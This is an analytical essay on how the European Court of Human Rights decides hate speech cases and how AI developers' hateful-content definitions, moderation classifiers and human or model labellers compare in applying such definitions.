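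The target of the speech also doesn't explain the outcome of some cases about religion and the state. In *Tagiyev and Huseynov v. Azerbaijan* (2019), an article called the Prophet Muhammad "a frightful creature" and suggested that Muslims in Europe might one day be a few individuals or terrorists living in hiding. The Court accepted that some readers could see this as an abusive attack on Muslims, but still found a violation, partly because the national courts had not examined whether the author intended to incite hatred. In *Altıntaş v. Turkey* (2020), a journalist praised long-dead hostage-takers as "young revolutionaries" and called the security forces' response a massacre. The Court ruled against him, again referring to *Féret*.

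Sottiaux tentatively suggests that the Court may be stricter with illiberal governments, since the bad tendency test began in Belgian and French cases and the incitement test in Turkish ones. But Russia won *Atamanchuk* and Turkey won *Altıntaş* under the looser bad tendency test. Sottiaux also suggests that the judges disagree among themselves, which fits *Vejdeland* better.

### Denying a genocide

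The Court treats Holocaust denial almost as a fixed category. It regards the Holocaust as a clearly established historical fact and has consistently presumed that people who deny it are promoting hatred, so it usually relies on Article 17 to deny their speech protection. In *Witzsch v. Germany* (2005), it did so even though the speaker had denied only Hitler's and the Nazi party's responsibility, and only in a private letter. The Court considered the letter's privacy irrelevant.

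Switzerland lost *Perinçek*, a case about a politician who had called the Armenian genocide "an international lie". The Court presumes hatred in Holocaust cases, but here it looked for hatred and found none. Perinçek had disputed the legal label without denying the massacres, and he had not expressed contempt for the victims. He was also speaking in Switzerland about events in the Ottoman Empire some 90 years earlier.

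Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2021), in *Hate Speech and the European Court of Human Rights*, call this a double standard. Two judges in *Perinçek* also objected, writing that an Armenian's sufferings under genocide "are not worth less than those of a Jew". The Court explained the distinction by saying that Holocaust denial is the main driver of antisemitism and that many of the states concerned have a direct connection with Nazi crimes. Those reasons may justify a stricter starting point, but they don't explain why the privacy of a letter should be irrelevant.

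Of the kinds of speech discussed here, Holocaust denial leads to the most predictable rulings. They are predictable because the Court applies a fixed presumption, which means largely giving up the contextual approach in these cases. The Court's legal reasoning still varies. It rejected similar complaints in two German cases from 2019 and 2020, but it assessed the speech under Article 10 only in the second, and it brought Article 17 into that assessment.

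### The courier and the mayor

The Court returned to abuse of officials in *Case of Miladze v. Georgia* (19 May 2026). Irakli Miladze, a food courier in Tbilisi, had worked for at least ten hours on his scooter on a snowy day in December 2022. He then posted a TikTok video complaining that the police fined couriers for using bus lanes but let State Security Service staff drive in them. Between these complaints he swore repeatedly, in sexual terms, at the mayor, city employees and the police. The video had more than 100,000 views and 600 shares.

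A Georgian court fined Miladze 2,000 lari for disorderly conduct and for insulting police officers. An appeal court dismissed the second charge, because he had not insulted any particular officer on duty, and reduced the fine to the minimum of 500 lari, about 180 euros. The European Court unanimously found no violation. It considered the video's content, context, reach and likely impact, as well as the national courts' reasoning and the penalty. It accepted that Miladze was contributing to a debate about transport, but held that his language amounted to "wanton denigration" and served no satirical or stylistic purpose.

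The Court did not treat the video as hate speech, so the case provides little direct evidence about Sottiaux's tests. Its outcome still seems inconsistent with *Savva Terentyev*, since the Court apparently protects writing about burning police officers but not swearing at them and the mayor. The Court distinguished the cases on two grounds, both of which are reasonable differences in context. Terentyev had few readers, while TikTok's algorithm had spread Miladze's video rapidly, including among young people. Terentyev had also faced criminal proceedings, while Miladze received only a small administrative fine.

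The Court's expectations of officials are harder to reconcile. In Terentyev's case, it said the police should show particular tolerance, but in Miladze's it stressed that civil servants may need protection from abusive verbal attacks. Gionata Bouché points out in *The Politics of Provocation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Court has protected people who called a senior police officer "scum" and a politician an "idiot". Bouché acknowledges that Miladze's language was cruder, but the Court has often said that vulgarity alone doesn't decide a case.

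The Court is also inconsistent about audience size. A small readership helped Terentyev and the poet in *Karataş*, but Lilliendahl lost despite having one. A court that considers context can give the same fact different weight in different cases, but this Court seldom explains why it has done so, and lawyers need that explanation to advise the next speaker.

### What the numbers show

Mchangama and Alkiviadou, then at the Danish think tank Justitia, tried to examine every hate speech case in the Convention system from 1979 to 2020. They included speech that attacked protected characteristics, promoted violence, glorified terrorism or promoted totalitarianism. They found 60 cases, 53 decided by the Court and seven from the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine complaints before the Court did.

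Speakers had brought 57 of the cases and targets the other three. The speakers' cases ended as follows:

| Result | Share of speakers' cases |
|---|---|
| Violation of Article 10: the speaker won | 38% |
| No violation | 21% |
| Complaint rejected as manifestly ill-founded | 32% |
| Complaint rejected as incompatible with the Convention | 9% |

Speakers therefore lost 62% of the time. The article's statement that restrictions survived in "just over one out of three" cases must be a slip, because its own figures give nearly two out of three. Article 17 played a part in 15 of the 60 cases, and the words "hate speech" appeared in only 21.

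These figures can't show whether the Court is consistent. A consistent court could reject nearly all complaints or hardly any, depending on which cases people brought. The loss rate fits the paper's other criticism better, that the Court allows too many restrictions, but judging that would also require knowing how strong the complaints were.

They also claim that, among cases about hatred against protected characteristics, the Court protected the speech only in *Aksu*, a case brought by a target of the speech. This is too strong, since they also discuss *Erbakan v. Turkey* (2006), in which a politician who had attacked "infidels" and Christians won. But if the claim is even roughly right, it counts against their description of the case-law as arbitrary, because a lawyer could predict most results from whether the speaker had attacked a minority or the government.

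Their better evidence of inconsistency comes from comparing cases. In *Norwood v. the United Kingdom* (2004), a man had put up a poster showing the Twin Towers in flames with the words "Islam out of Britain". The Court used Article 17 to exclude the poster from free-speech protection. Five years later, Belgium asked the Court to do the same with Féret's leaflets, and the Court refused without explaining how they differed from the poster. Both men lost, but only Féret had the chance to argue that his punishment was unnecessary.

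Alkiviadou developed the criticism in a 2025 book. In *Hate Speech and the European Court of Human Rights*, her summary for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, she says that she wants the Court to adopt a consistent definition, set a high threshold of harm and use research to show that a kind of speech causes the harm attributed to it. She does not want to replace the whole European approach. (The summary wrongly says that the Court found no violation in *Perinçek*.) In another post on the blog, she criticises the Court for referring to "social tension" and trust in democratic institutions without saying how anyone could measure the damage. She also shows that *Féret* is still influential. In *Zemmour v. France* (2022), the Court relied on it to uphold a fine imposed on a journalist and politician for televised remarks about Muslims.

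### Differences the Court can defend

Some of the differences are what a contextual approach should produce. Sweden's Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases under the same law, for reasons that anyone can examine. In November 2005 it acquitted a pastor who had expressed contempt for homosexuals in a sermon, and several months later it convicted the four men in *Vejdeland*. The appeal court had thought that the pastor's acquittal required it to acquit the four men too. The Supreme Court's majority disagreed because the pastor had been addressing his own congregation and drawing on biblical quotations, while the four men had entered a school to which they had no free access and left leaflets for pupils who had no chance to refuse them.

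States also differ in their history and law. In *Fáber v. Hungary* (2012), the Court protected a man who had displayed a striped flag with fascist associations near an anti-racist demonstration. In *Nix v. Germany* (2018), it allowed Germany to punish a blogger for using a picture of Heinrich Himmler with a swastika to criticise an employment office, although it accepted that he had not meant to spread Nazi propaganda. The Court noted that Hungary had never banned the flag, whereas Germany had banned Nazi symbols because of its past. Mchangama and Alkiviadou find the contrast between the rulings perplexing, but these differences make it understandable, even if one thinks the German conviction harsh.

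There is also a case for protecting vulnerable groups more strongly. When Sweden extended its law to cover homosexuals, its government argued that Nazi and other far-right propaganda against them as a group had helped to cause attacks on individuals. If that is right, contempt for a minority can be dangerous even when nobody calls for violence, and a rule that restricts speech only when violence is imminent would act too late. The Court need not wait for violence to break out, though Alkiviadou can fairly ask for evidence, in each kind of case, that the speech contributes to attacks.

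These arguments justify many of the different outcomes, but they don't justify the Court requiring proof of intention in *Kilin* and hardly any in *Atamanchuk*, or applying Article 17 to Norwood's poster but not to Féret's leaflets.

### A missing definition or a missing test?

The Court has no definition of which expressions count as hate speech, and no stable test for what a state must prove before it may punish them. Its critics often treat these two gaps as the same problem.

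A definition would have helped in some of these cases. With a list of protected characteristics, the Russian courts could not have stretched "social group" to include the police. A definition could also have specified whether an attack on Islam counts as an attack on Muslims, the disputed point in *Norwood*. But it would not have settled whether a state must prove intention, or how likely and how imminent the harm has to be. The judges in *Vejdeland* all agreed that Sweden could punish the men for the leaflets, but they disagreed about why. They could still have disagreed under a definition that used words such as "promote" or "justify".

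The evidence therefore suggests that the inconsistency comes mainly from the lack of a uniform test. Sottiaux proposes one with two parts. The Court would drop the bad tendency test and judge the wider effects of speech by uniform incitement criteria, explaining when harm has to be imminent and what counts as proof of intention. It would also recognise intentional intimidation as a separate category of unprotected speech, covering serious threats and insults aimed at particular people. Under this test, the people who threatened R.B. would still be unprotected, but Lilliendahl, who neither called for action nor singled anyone out, would probably have won.

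Alkiviadou suggests starting from the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document of 2012 on incitement to hatred. It calls for a high threshold, treats criminal penalties as a last resort and lists six factors to consider. Most of them resemble what the Court already looks at, but the Plan names intention and the likelihood of harm expressly, so a court using it could not pass over them as easily as the Court did in *Féret*. The two comments that Sottiaux compares would look like this:

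| Rabat factor | Terentyev | Lilliendahl |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political context | An election campaign, just after police searched an opposition newspaper | A heated local debate about teaching in schools |
| Status of the speaker | A little-known blogger | A private individual with no prominent platform |
| Intent to incite the audience against a group | Disputed; he said he was exaggerating | Iceland's Supreme Court did not require it |
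| Content and form | A violent image, which the Court read as a metaphor | Two slurs and expressions of disgust, with no call to act |
| Extent of dissemination | Few readers | Unlikely to attract wide attention |
| Likelihood of harm, including imminence | No real risk of violence, in the Court's view | Not something the Court required Iceland to show |

Both men would probably win under these factors, which would remove the contradiction by protecting Lilliendahl. But the Plan does not say how much weight to give each factor. A judge who thought the slurs mattered most could apply all six and still uphold Lilliendahl's conviction.

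## How do AI developers define hateful content today?

AI developers write definitions of hateful content, but most are only a sentence or two long. They usually specify which characteristics are protected, but not how bad a remark has to be to count as hateful.

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text in 13 categories. Its hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on any of eight characteristics. Hateful content about groups not defined by these characteristics, such as chess players, counts as harassment.

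Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for everyone who uses the company's Claude models. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents. Users may not incite, facilitate or promote "hateful behavior", a term the policy does not define. They also may not engage in or promote discrimination based on protected attributes.

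Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are classifiers that check content against a written policy. Developers can download and run them, and can replace the default policies, which appear in Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

The fifth text belongs to AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots from the industry association MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazard categories and explains how to judge a chatbot's responses. A response fails the hate category if it demeans or dehumanises people because of their "sensitive, personal characteristics".

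| | OpenAI moderation | Anthropic usage policy | Google ShieldGemma | Meta Llama Guard 4 | AILuminate (Ghosh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Current in late 2026 | November 2026 | 2024 | Undated | 2025 |
| Characteristics | Closed list of eight | Eight named, list open | Eleven named, list open | Closed list of eleven | No list in the definition |
| Acts | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate | Promoting hateful behaviour; discrimination | Slurs, calls to violence, promoting discrimination, dehumanising, belittling, vilifying | Hateful content; negative stereotypes | Demeaning or dehumanising |
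| People or ideas | Unclear | Individuals and groups, for discrimination | "Identity and/or protected attributes" | People, for hateful content | People |
| Severity | Separate category for hate with violence or serious harm | No scale | No scale | No scale | No scale |
| Exceptions | None | None for hate | Positive references to a group | None | Stories, education, documentary use |
| Intent or effect | No test | No test beyond verbs such as "incite" | No test | No test | Presumption of benign intent in ambiguous cases |

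### How the wording matters

The invented comment "Deaf people are too stupid to vote" belittles people because of a disability, so it violates ShieldGemma's default policy. It is also a negative stereotype, which Llama Guard's policy forbids, and it would very probably count as demeaning under AILuminate. Anthropic's policy probably covers it as promoting discrimination. OpenAI's definition is less clear, because it defines its hate category with the word "hate", and contempt may not count as hate. But content only has to "express" hate to qualify, which is a lower threshold than inciting or promoting it.

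Meta has more than one definition of hateful content. The default policy that developers give Llama Guard 4 forbids content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", without limiting this to protected characteristics. Read literally, it covers a joke about boring accountants. But in NVIDIA's copy of the Llama Guard 4 model card, the hate category covers responses that "demean or dehumanize" people. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page uses the same wording for the previous version and does not mention stereotypes. A remark that Italians are always late would fit the stereotype rule better than the rule against dehumanising people.

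Google's page for ShieldGemma also contains two definitions of hate speech. The main guideline lists age and veteran status. An example on the same page uses a shorter rule that omits both and matches OpenAI's definition almost word for word. A developer who copied the example would lose the explicit protection for old people. Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how a developer words the policy, so the difference could affect its results.

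Anthropic has changed its policy's wording. An older version, under the heading "Violent, hateful, or threatening content", prohibited encouraging "hate speech or discriminatory practices that could cause harm". A later version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, ended its list of protected attributes with "any other identifying trait". The current policy's section on hateful behaviour contains neither the term "hate speech" nor the older version's reference to possible harm. The current policy also drops "any other identifying trait" and adds caste and disability, but it introduces the list with "including", so other attributes may still count.

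The texts also differ on attacks on a religion itself, which was the disputed point in *Norwood*. Llama Guard's rule on hateful content and AILuminate's definition both concern attacks on people. ShieldGemma's guideline covers content that targets "identity and/or protected attributes", which could include the religion itself. OpenAI's phrase "hate based on [...] religion" could be read either way. Google gives "denial of tragic events" as an example of harassment, which brings its guideline closer to the Court's cases on genocide denial. But harassment has to target "another individual", and it's unclear whom a general denial targets.

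None of the five texts has a scale from mild to severe hate. OpenAI comes closest, with a separate category for hateful content that includes violence or serious harm. Its scores from 0 to 1 measure the model's confidence that the content belongs in a category, not its severity. A mild insult that clearly fits the definition can therefore score higher than an ambiguous call for murder.

The exceptions matter for the deaf campaigner who quotes the comment to complain about it. AILuminate allows otherwise hateful content for educational purposes, and lets characters in a story say things that a chatbot should not. Under AILuminate, victims should be portrayed respectfully. ShieldGemma's only exception is for positive references to a protected person or group, which doesn't clearly cover a quoted insult. None of the hate definitions explicitly protects satire or counter-speech. A classifier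 may still detect that the campaigner opposes the insult, but these short definitions don't specify how it should treat the quote.

### Which of the Court's factors are missing?

| What the Court considers | Nearest counterpart in the five texts |
|---|---|
| A call for violence | Bans on incitement, or a separate category for threats |
| The group's vulnerability and history | A list of characteristics, with no extra weight for groups that have suffered persecution |
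| The form of the statement | AILuminate's exceptions for stories, education and documentary use |
| The speaker's intention | AILuminate's presumption of benign intent, and the use of prompts to understand what the user wanted |
| The speaker's standing | None |
| The size and kind of audience | None |
| The political and social climate | None |
| The likelihood of harm | None |

The lists of characteristics treat majorities and minorities alike. An insult to Christians counts as much as one to Muslims, whichever group is larger or has suffered more discrimination. The Court, by contrast, gave weight to the vulnerability of Roma in *Budinova and Chaprazov*. A rule that ignores vulnerability is easier to apply and explain, but it removes one reason to treat some remarks more strictly.

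The missing factors mostly concern facts outside the text. A classifier that receives only a sentence can't determine whether a party leader or a pensioner wrote it, whether twelve people or a million will read it, or whether there were riots the day before. A social network has some of that information, but a developer whose chatbot drafts a speech for an anonymous user has much less.

Ghosh and colleagues also explain that AILuminate's taxonomy classifies hazardous content, meaning content that could be a source of harm. They did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. The taxonomy is therefore closer to Sottiaux's bad tendency test than to his incitement test, since nobody has to show that the words were likely to cause harm.

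AILuminate's developers tried to include local knowledge in the test prompts. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers to produce 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate. Other suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the Indian context. The local experts could make the prompts more realistic, but AILuminate version 1.0 applies the same safety policy everywhere.

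Even without these factors, the five texts would probably distinguish Lilliendahl's comment from Terentyev's, much as the Court did. Lilliendahl demeaned people because of their sexual orientation. Terentyev attacked police officers, and AILuminate expressly allows responses that demean people for their profession. His passage about ovens could still count as threatening harassment under OpenAI's categories or as encouraging violent crime under AILuminate's. A classifier might recognise from the wording that the passage was a metaphor, as the Court did, but it would have trouble judging the risk to officers.

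### Requests, answers and posts

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for five prejudiced remarks about deaf people to discuss in class. A developer can apply its hate category to the request or the answer. If a pupil later posts one of the remarks under a deaf classmate's photograph, a social network can apply a hate category to the post. The right decision may differ each time, even though the remark is the same.

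To judge the request, the developer has to consider what the teacher wants to do. Anthropic's policy covers the use of its products, and discussing prejudice in class does not promote hateful behaviour. ShieldGemma's policy for requests, however, bars prompts that "contain or seek generation of" belittling content, so a strict reading would block the teacher. A filter can also miss harmful requests. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that users sometimes craft harmless-looking inputs to manipulate a model into giving a harmful answer.

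A developer that filters answers has to judge the text the model has produced. AILuminate's evaluators do this too, using the prompt only as context and as evidence of what the user wanted, so they could accept the five remarks as educational. Llama Guard likewise receives the user's message when it checks an answer, but not the answer when it checks a request. Filters can flag harmless answers as well as miss hateful ones. OpenAI warns that its model may flag even a refusal if the refusal discusses harmful content, and advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block text automatically. *HateBench* (2025), which tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models, found that they struggled to classify hate speech from newer models, which typically have a larger vocabulary.

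The pupil's post most closely resembles the Court's cases because it has a human speaker, an audience and a target, and the network that removes it restricts what a person has said to others. A chatbot's answer has no human speaker in the same sense. At first it may reach only the teacher, who might delete it or send it to thousands of people. The Court's factors are easiest to apply to posts. For requests and answers, a developer needs substitutes, such as the user's apparent purpose and how easily someone could use the text to abuse others.

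A classifier that works well on one kind of text may do badly on another, so developers shouldn't assume that good results on one test will carry over to their own use. Google compared moderation systems using the F1 score, which combines how much harmful content a system catches with how often its flags are correct. A perfect system scores 1. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.790 on OpenAI's own test set but only 0.254 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. However, Google was comparing a competitor with its own product, and the scores are not for hate speech alone.

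### Seven systems, one set of sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) measured how differently seven systems score the same text. The study tested moderation services from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective API, an older service that scores toxicity. The four language models are now several generations old, but the study is still useful because its set of test sentences was large and systematic.

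The researchers built each hostile sentence by combining "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and one of 55 phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Many sentences ended with a further phrase that called for action against the group, sometimes violence. This produced 958,500 hostile sentences. The researchers added almost 380,000 positive and neutral ones to see which systems flagged harmless text.

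On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hostile sentences an average score of 0.943, compared with 0.569 for GPT-4o and 0.514 for Perspective. The standard deviation of the seven systems' scores, which measures how far apart they were, exceeded 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed much more closely about some of the worst slurs.

Two groups show how the pattern varied:

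| System | Hostile sentences about "woke people" | The same sentences about "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service scored the sentences about Christians almost twice as high as those about "woke people". This fits its written definition, which lists religion but not political outlook. Mistral's service gave the two sets of sentences nearly the same scores.

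The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Scores also differed for sentences that praised a group but used a slur to name it. For racial slurs, especially those against Black people, Claude's scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. The written definitions do little to resolve this. ShieldGemma's default policy, for instance, forbids racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, and it does not specify which rule applies when a sentence contains both.

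A high score is not necessarily correct. The hostile phrases included "are too sensitive" and "don't work hard enough", and the groups included rich people, so the dataset counts some fairly ordinary complaints as hate speech. The sentences also had no speaker, audience or occasion, so the Court would have had trouble deciding many of them too.

### Is it the definition, the model or the threshold?

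The study can't show what share of the disagreement comes from each. The researchers gave the four language models no definition of hate speech, to see how each model interpreted the term. All four received the same short instruction to rate the text from 1 to 10 and state whether it needed flagging. Differences in instructions therefore can't explain why Mistral Large averaged 0.797 and GPT-4o 0.569. The models themselves must differ, though the difference may partly reflect definitions that their developers used in training.

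In a preliminary test, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences and ran each combination ten times. Some prompts included specific definitions of hate speech. Each model's answers were consistent across the prompts, with agreement above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the models disagreed substantially with each other. This suggests that changing the definition made less difference than changing the model. The test isn't conclusive, because similar definitions would produce similar answers on blatant sentences anyway. But a definition that excluded political groups, for example, should change a model's answers about "woke people" if the model follows it.

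The two moderation services are harder to compare because their developers differ in training, models and thresholds. OpenAI's jump between "woke people" and Christians suggests that differences in what the written policies cover explain some of the gap with Mistral. They can't explain the whole gap, because the systems also disagreed about groups that nearly every policy protects. For Asians, average scores ranged from 0.627 on Perspective to 0.999 on Mistral's service.

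The two moderation services also use different thresholds. From the results, the researchers inferred that OpenAI's service flagged sentences above about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. Only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. But Mistral's scores were so high that few of the hostile sentences would have fallen below its higher threshold. A developer could change either threshold without changing how the underlying model ranks the sentences.

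The language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large may have agreed more often on what to flag than their average scores suggest, because GPT-4o gave lower scores but also tended to flag sentences at lower scores. The paper does not report how often the systems' yes-or-no decisions differed, which would be the most useful figure for a developer choosing between them.

The scores also measure different things. The language models rated how extreme the hate was, the moderation services reported their confidence that the content belonged in a category, and Perspective scored toxicity. Part of the gap between Perspective and the others therefore comes from differences in what the researchers asked each system to measure. The four language models are easier to compare because they all rated the same thing, but their scores still differ considerably.

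Later work has not settled the question. *xList-Hate* (2026), which proposes a checklist for detecting hate speech, reviews several studies and concludes that systems built on language models do not share a single, stable idea of it. The Annenberg School for Communication reported that Fasching and Lelkes would next compare the systems with human perceptions and American legal definitions. To separate the causes, researchers would also need to give several models the same written definitions, vary one definition at a time, and compare the models' yes-or-no decisions after adjusting the thresholds.

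Developers can't treat the published wording as the whole definition. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores. So the same comment could get a different decision next year even if the definition stays the same.

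## Does a written definition make people and models label alike?

The main argument for fixed definitions is that everyone working from the same text should give the same comment the same label. Researchers have tested this with people and, more recently, with language models. A short definition does little to improve agreement between people, while a long guideline can help much more, although people can also agree on a wrong label.

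### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two labellers read the same 100 posts. Each marks 20 of them as hateful, and they give the same label to 80. That sounds good, but most of the posts are harmless, so the two would often agree even if they labelled at random. By chance, both would mark a post as hateful 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20) and as harmless 64% of the time (0.80 × 0.80), which adds up to 68%. The corrected score is their gain over chance, divided by the largest gain they could have made:

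(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labellers' score is low because, although both marked the same 10 posts as hateful, each marked another 10 that the other thought harmless.

For two labellers, researchers usually use a version of this score called Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also work for larger groups. The formulas differ, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable. When a category is very rare, a few disagreements can lower the score a lot.

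### Short definitions and long guidelines

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) was an early test that used German tweets about the refugee crisis. The researchers first labelled 541 tweets themselves, with two people labelling each tweet. They knew the definitions in the literature, but their agreement reached an alpha of only 0.38.

They then showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users. For 25 of them, Twitter's definition of hateful conduct appeared above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the people with the definition did not agree more consistently than the others. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty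 does no harm.

Seeing the definition also made people more likely to give the same answer on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned. People who hadn't seen it called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Among those who had seen it, both figures were 32.6%, and they answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. This may be because Twitter worded its definition as a prohibition, beginning "You may not". The definition seems to have changed people's views on what should happen to hate speech, but it didn't help them agree on which tweets were hateful.

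Ross and colleagues concluded that labellers needed more detailed instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, compared short and detailed instructions directly. They randomly divided 60 labellers into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts:

| What the labellers received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
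|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The group with the short definition agreed no better than the people who gave their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues suggest that these labellers also fell back on their own views. Because all three groups read the same posts, the detailed guideline's success can't be due to easier posts. But this was one experiment with one detailed guideline, and another might do worse.

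Most of the five developer texts compared earlier are closer in length to the short definition. People who label from such a text alone will probably disagree a lot. Some companies give their staff much longer guidelines. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used.

Labellers still disagree in recent work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people labelled German TikTok comments by answering two questions, one about whom a comment referred to and one about its attitude towards them. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.57 to 0.59 on the first question and 0.43 to 0.49 on the second. A list of protected characteristics helps with the first question but not much with the second.

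### Giving the definition to a model

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, repeated the question with language models. They collected 20 definitions and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of characteristics, exceptions and implicit hate. They recombined most of these elements into new definitions of varying detail and gave them to three small models. One of the three test sets was HateCheck, a collection of artificial sentences that test particular kinds of hateful and harmless speech. The table gives each model's F1 score on HateCheck, averaged over the hateful and harmless labels:

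| Model | No definition | HateCheck's own definition | Best of the researchers' definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.763 |

Llama 3 did best with no definition, possibly because it had already seen HateCheck during training. Mistral improved only when the definition included details such as implicit hate, while Flan-T5 improved with almost any definition. With HateCheck's own definition, the three models' scores were within 0.02 of each other. Similar scores don't show that the models labelled alike, because models with equal scores can make different mistakes. On a second test set, giving the models that set's definition moved their scores further apart.

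A definition can also change many of a model's labels while barely changing its score. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compared models' labels with and without a definition and found that adding one changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of them. In one test, a small Qwen model changed 19.1% of its labels, but its F1 score moved by only 0.7 percentage points, so the corrections and new mistakes must have largely cancelled out. A developer who looked only at the score might wrongly conclude that the definition made no difference.

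Neither result shows whether two models agree more when they are given the same written definition. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) measured this for models that read both images and text. Detailed rules increased agreement between most pairs of models, while explaining the reasons behind a policy made little difference. This resembles what Röttger and colleagues found with people. Agreement was very high on random posts, mainly because most of them were safe. It was lower on posts that moderators had acted on and on similar posts, where developers most need agreement.

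Fasching and Lelkes found in their preliminary test that changing the model mattered more than changing the definition. The newer results fit that finding but also suggest that detailed rules can narrow the gap between models.

### Turning a law into questions

If detail helps, legal definitions might seem a good source of it, because legislators and courts have often spent years refining them. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, used the European Union's Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, which obliges member states to make certain racist and xenophobic speech a crime. They turned its rule on incitement into yes-or-no questions, which in simplified form are:

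1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to someone as a member of a group?
2. Does race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin define that group?
3. Does the post incite hatred against the group or the person?
4. Does it incite violence against them?

A post is punishable if the answer is yes to the first two questions and to at least one of the others. The Framework Decision also requires the speech to be public, but public posts on social media always meet that condition.

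The second question excludes many comments because of the group they target. Muslims and French people are protected, but "refugees" and "foreigners" are too general. The invented comment about deaf voters and Lilliendahl's comment about homosexual people are both excluded, because neither disability nor sexual orientation is on the list. Member states can protect more groups than the Framework Decision requires. Iceland, which is outside the Union, also protects more groups in its own law.

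The third question is harder because the Framework Decision doesn't explain what inciting hatred means. Zufall and colleagues borrowed an explanation from German case law, which requires that the words go beyond rejection or contempt and that the speaker intend them to create or intensify a hostile attitude. Labellers therefore have to judge how strong the words are and what the speaker intended from a few lines of text. For the fourth question, violence includes assault, forced expulsion and pogroms.

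The researchers first tried the method on 156 invented posts, using the German law that implements the Framework Decision. *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) reports the kappas. Laypeople who had only the text of the law scored 0.31, and those who answered the questions scored 0.48. Public prosecutors, who relied on their training instead of the questions, scored 0.79.

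The prosecutors and the first group of laypeople were applying the same law, so its wording can't explain why the prosecutors agreed so much more. The prosecutors also knew how courts had interpreted the law, and probably shared habits from handling similar cases. The questions gave laypeople some of that knowledge, but far from all of it.

Zufall and colleagues then had two paid laypeople label 1,000 posts with questions adapted to the EU text, and a lawyer label 101 of them. The kappas were:

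| Question | The two laypeople | Each layperson with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a relevant target group? | 0.53 | 0.52 and 0.70 |
| Does the post incite violence? | 0.56 | 0.64 and 0.74 |
| Does it incite hatred? | 0.11 | 0.39 and 0.00 |
| Is it punishable? | 0.33 | 0.43 and 0.37 |

The researchers conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on how to interpret them. They disagree most about hatred, the element on which the law gives the least guidance, just as Iceland's judges disagreed about how much contempt was too much. These low scores should be treated with some caution, however, because only 14 posts were labelled in the end as inciting hatred and only 40 as punishable.

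A classifier trained on the labels had similar trouble. Its F1 score was 0.72 for inciting violence but only 0.11 for inciting hatred, for which it had very few examples. It also marked a call to castrate gay men as punishable, although the Framework Decision does not protect them, so it had apparently learned to detect violent hostility without learning which groups the law protects.

### Do models read the law?

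Ludwig and colleagues gave the invented posts to four language models from 2024, using prompts that named the law, quoted it, split it into questions, or added courts' definitions and examples. The highest agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.41. Splitting the law into questions had helped laypeople but usually made the models worse. Adding the courts' definitions to the questions raised all four models' scores.

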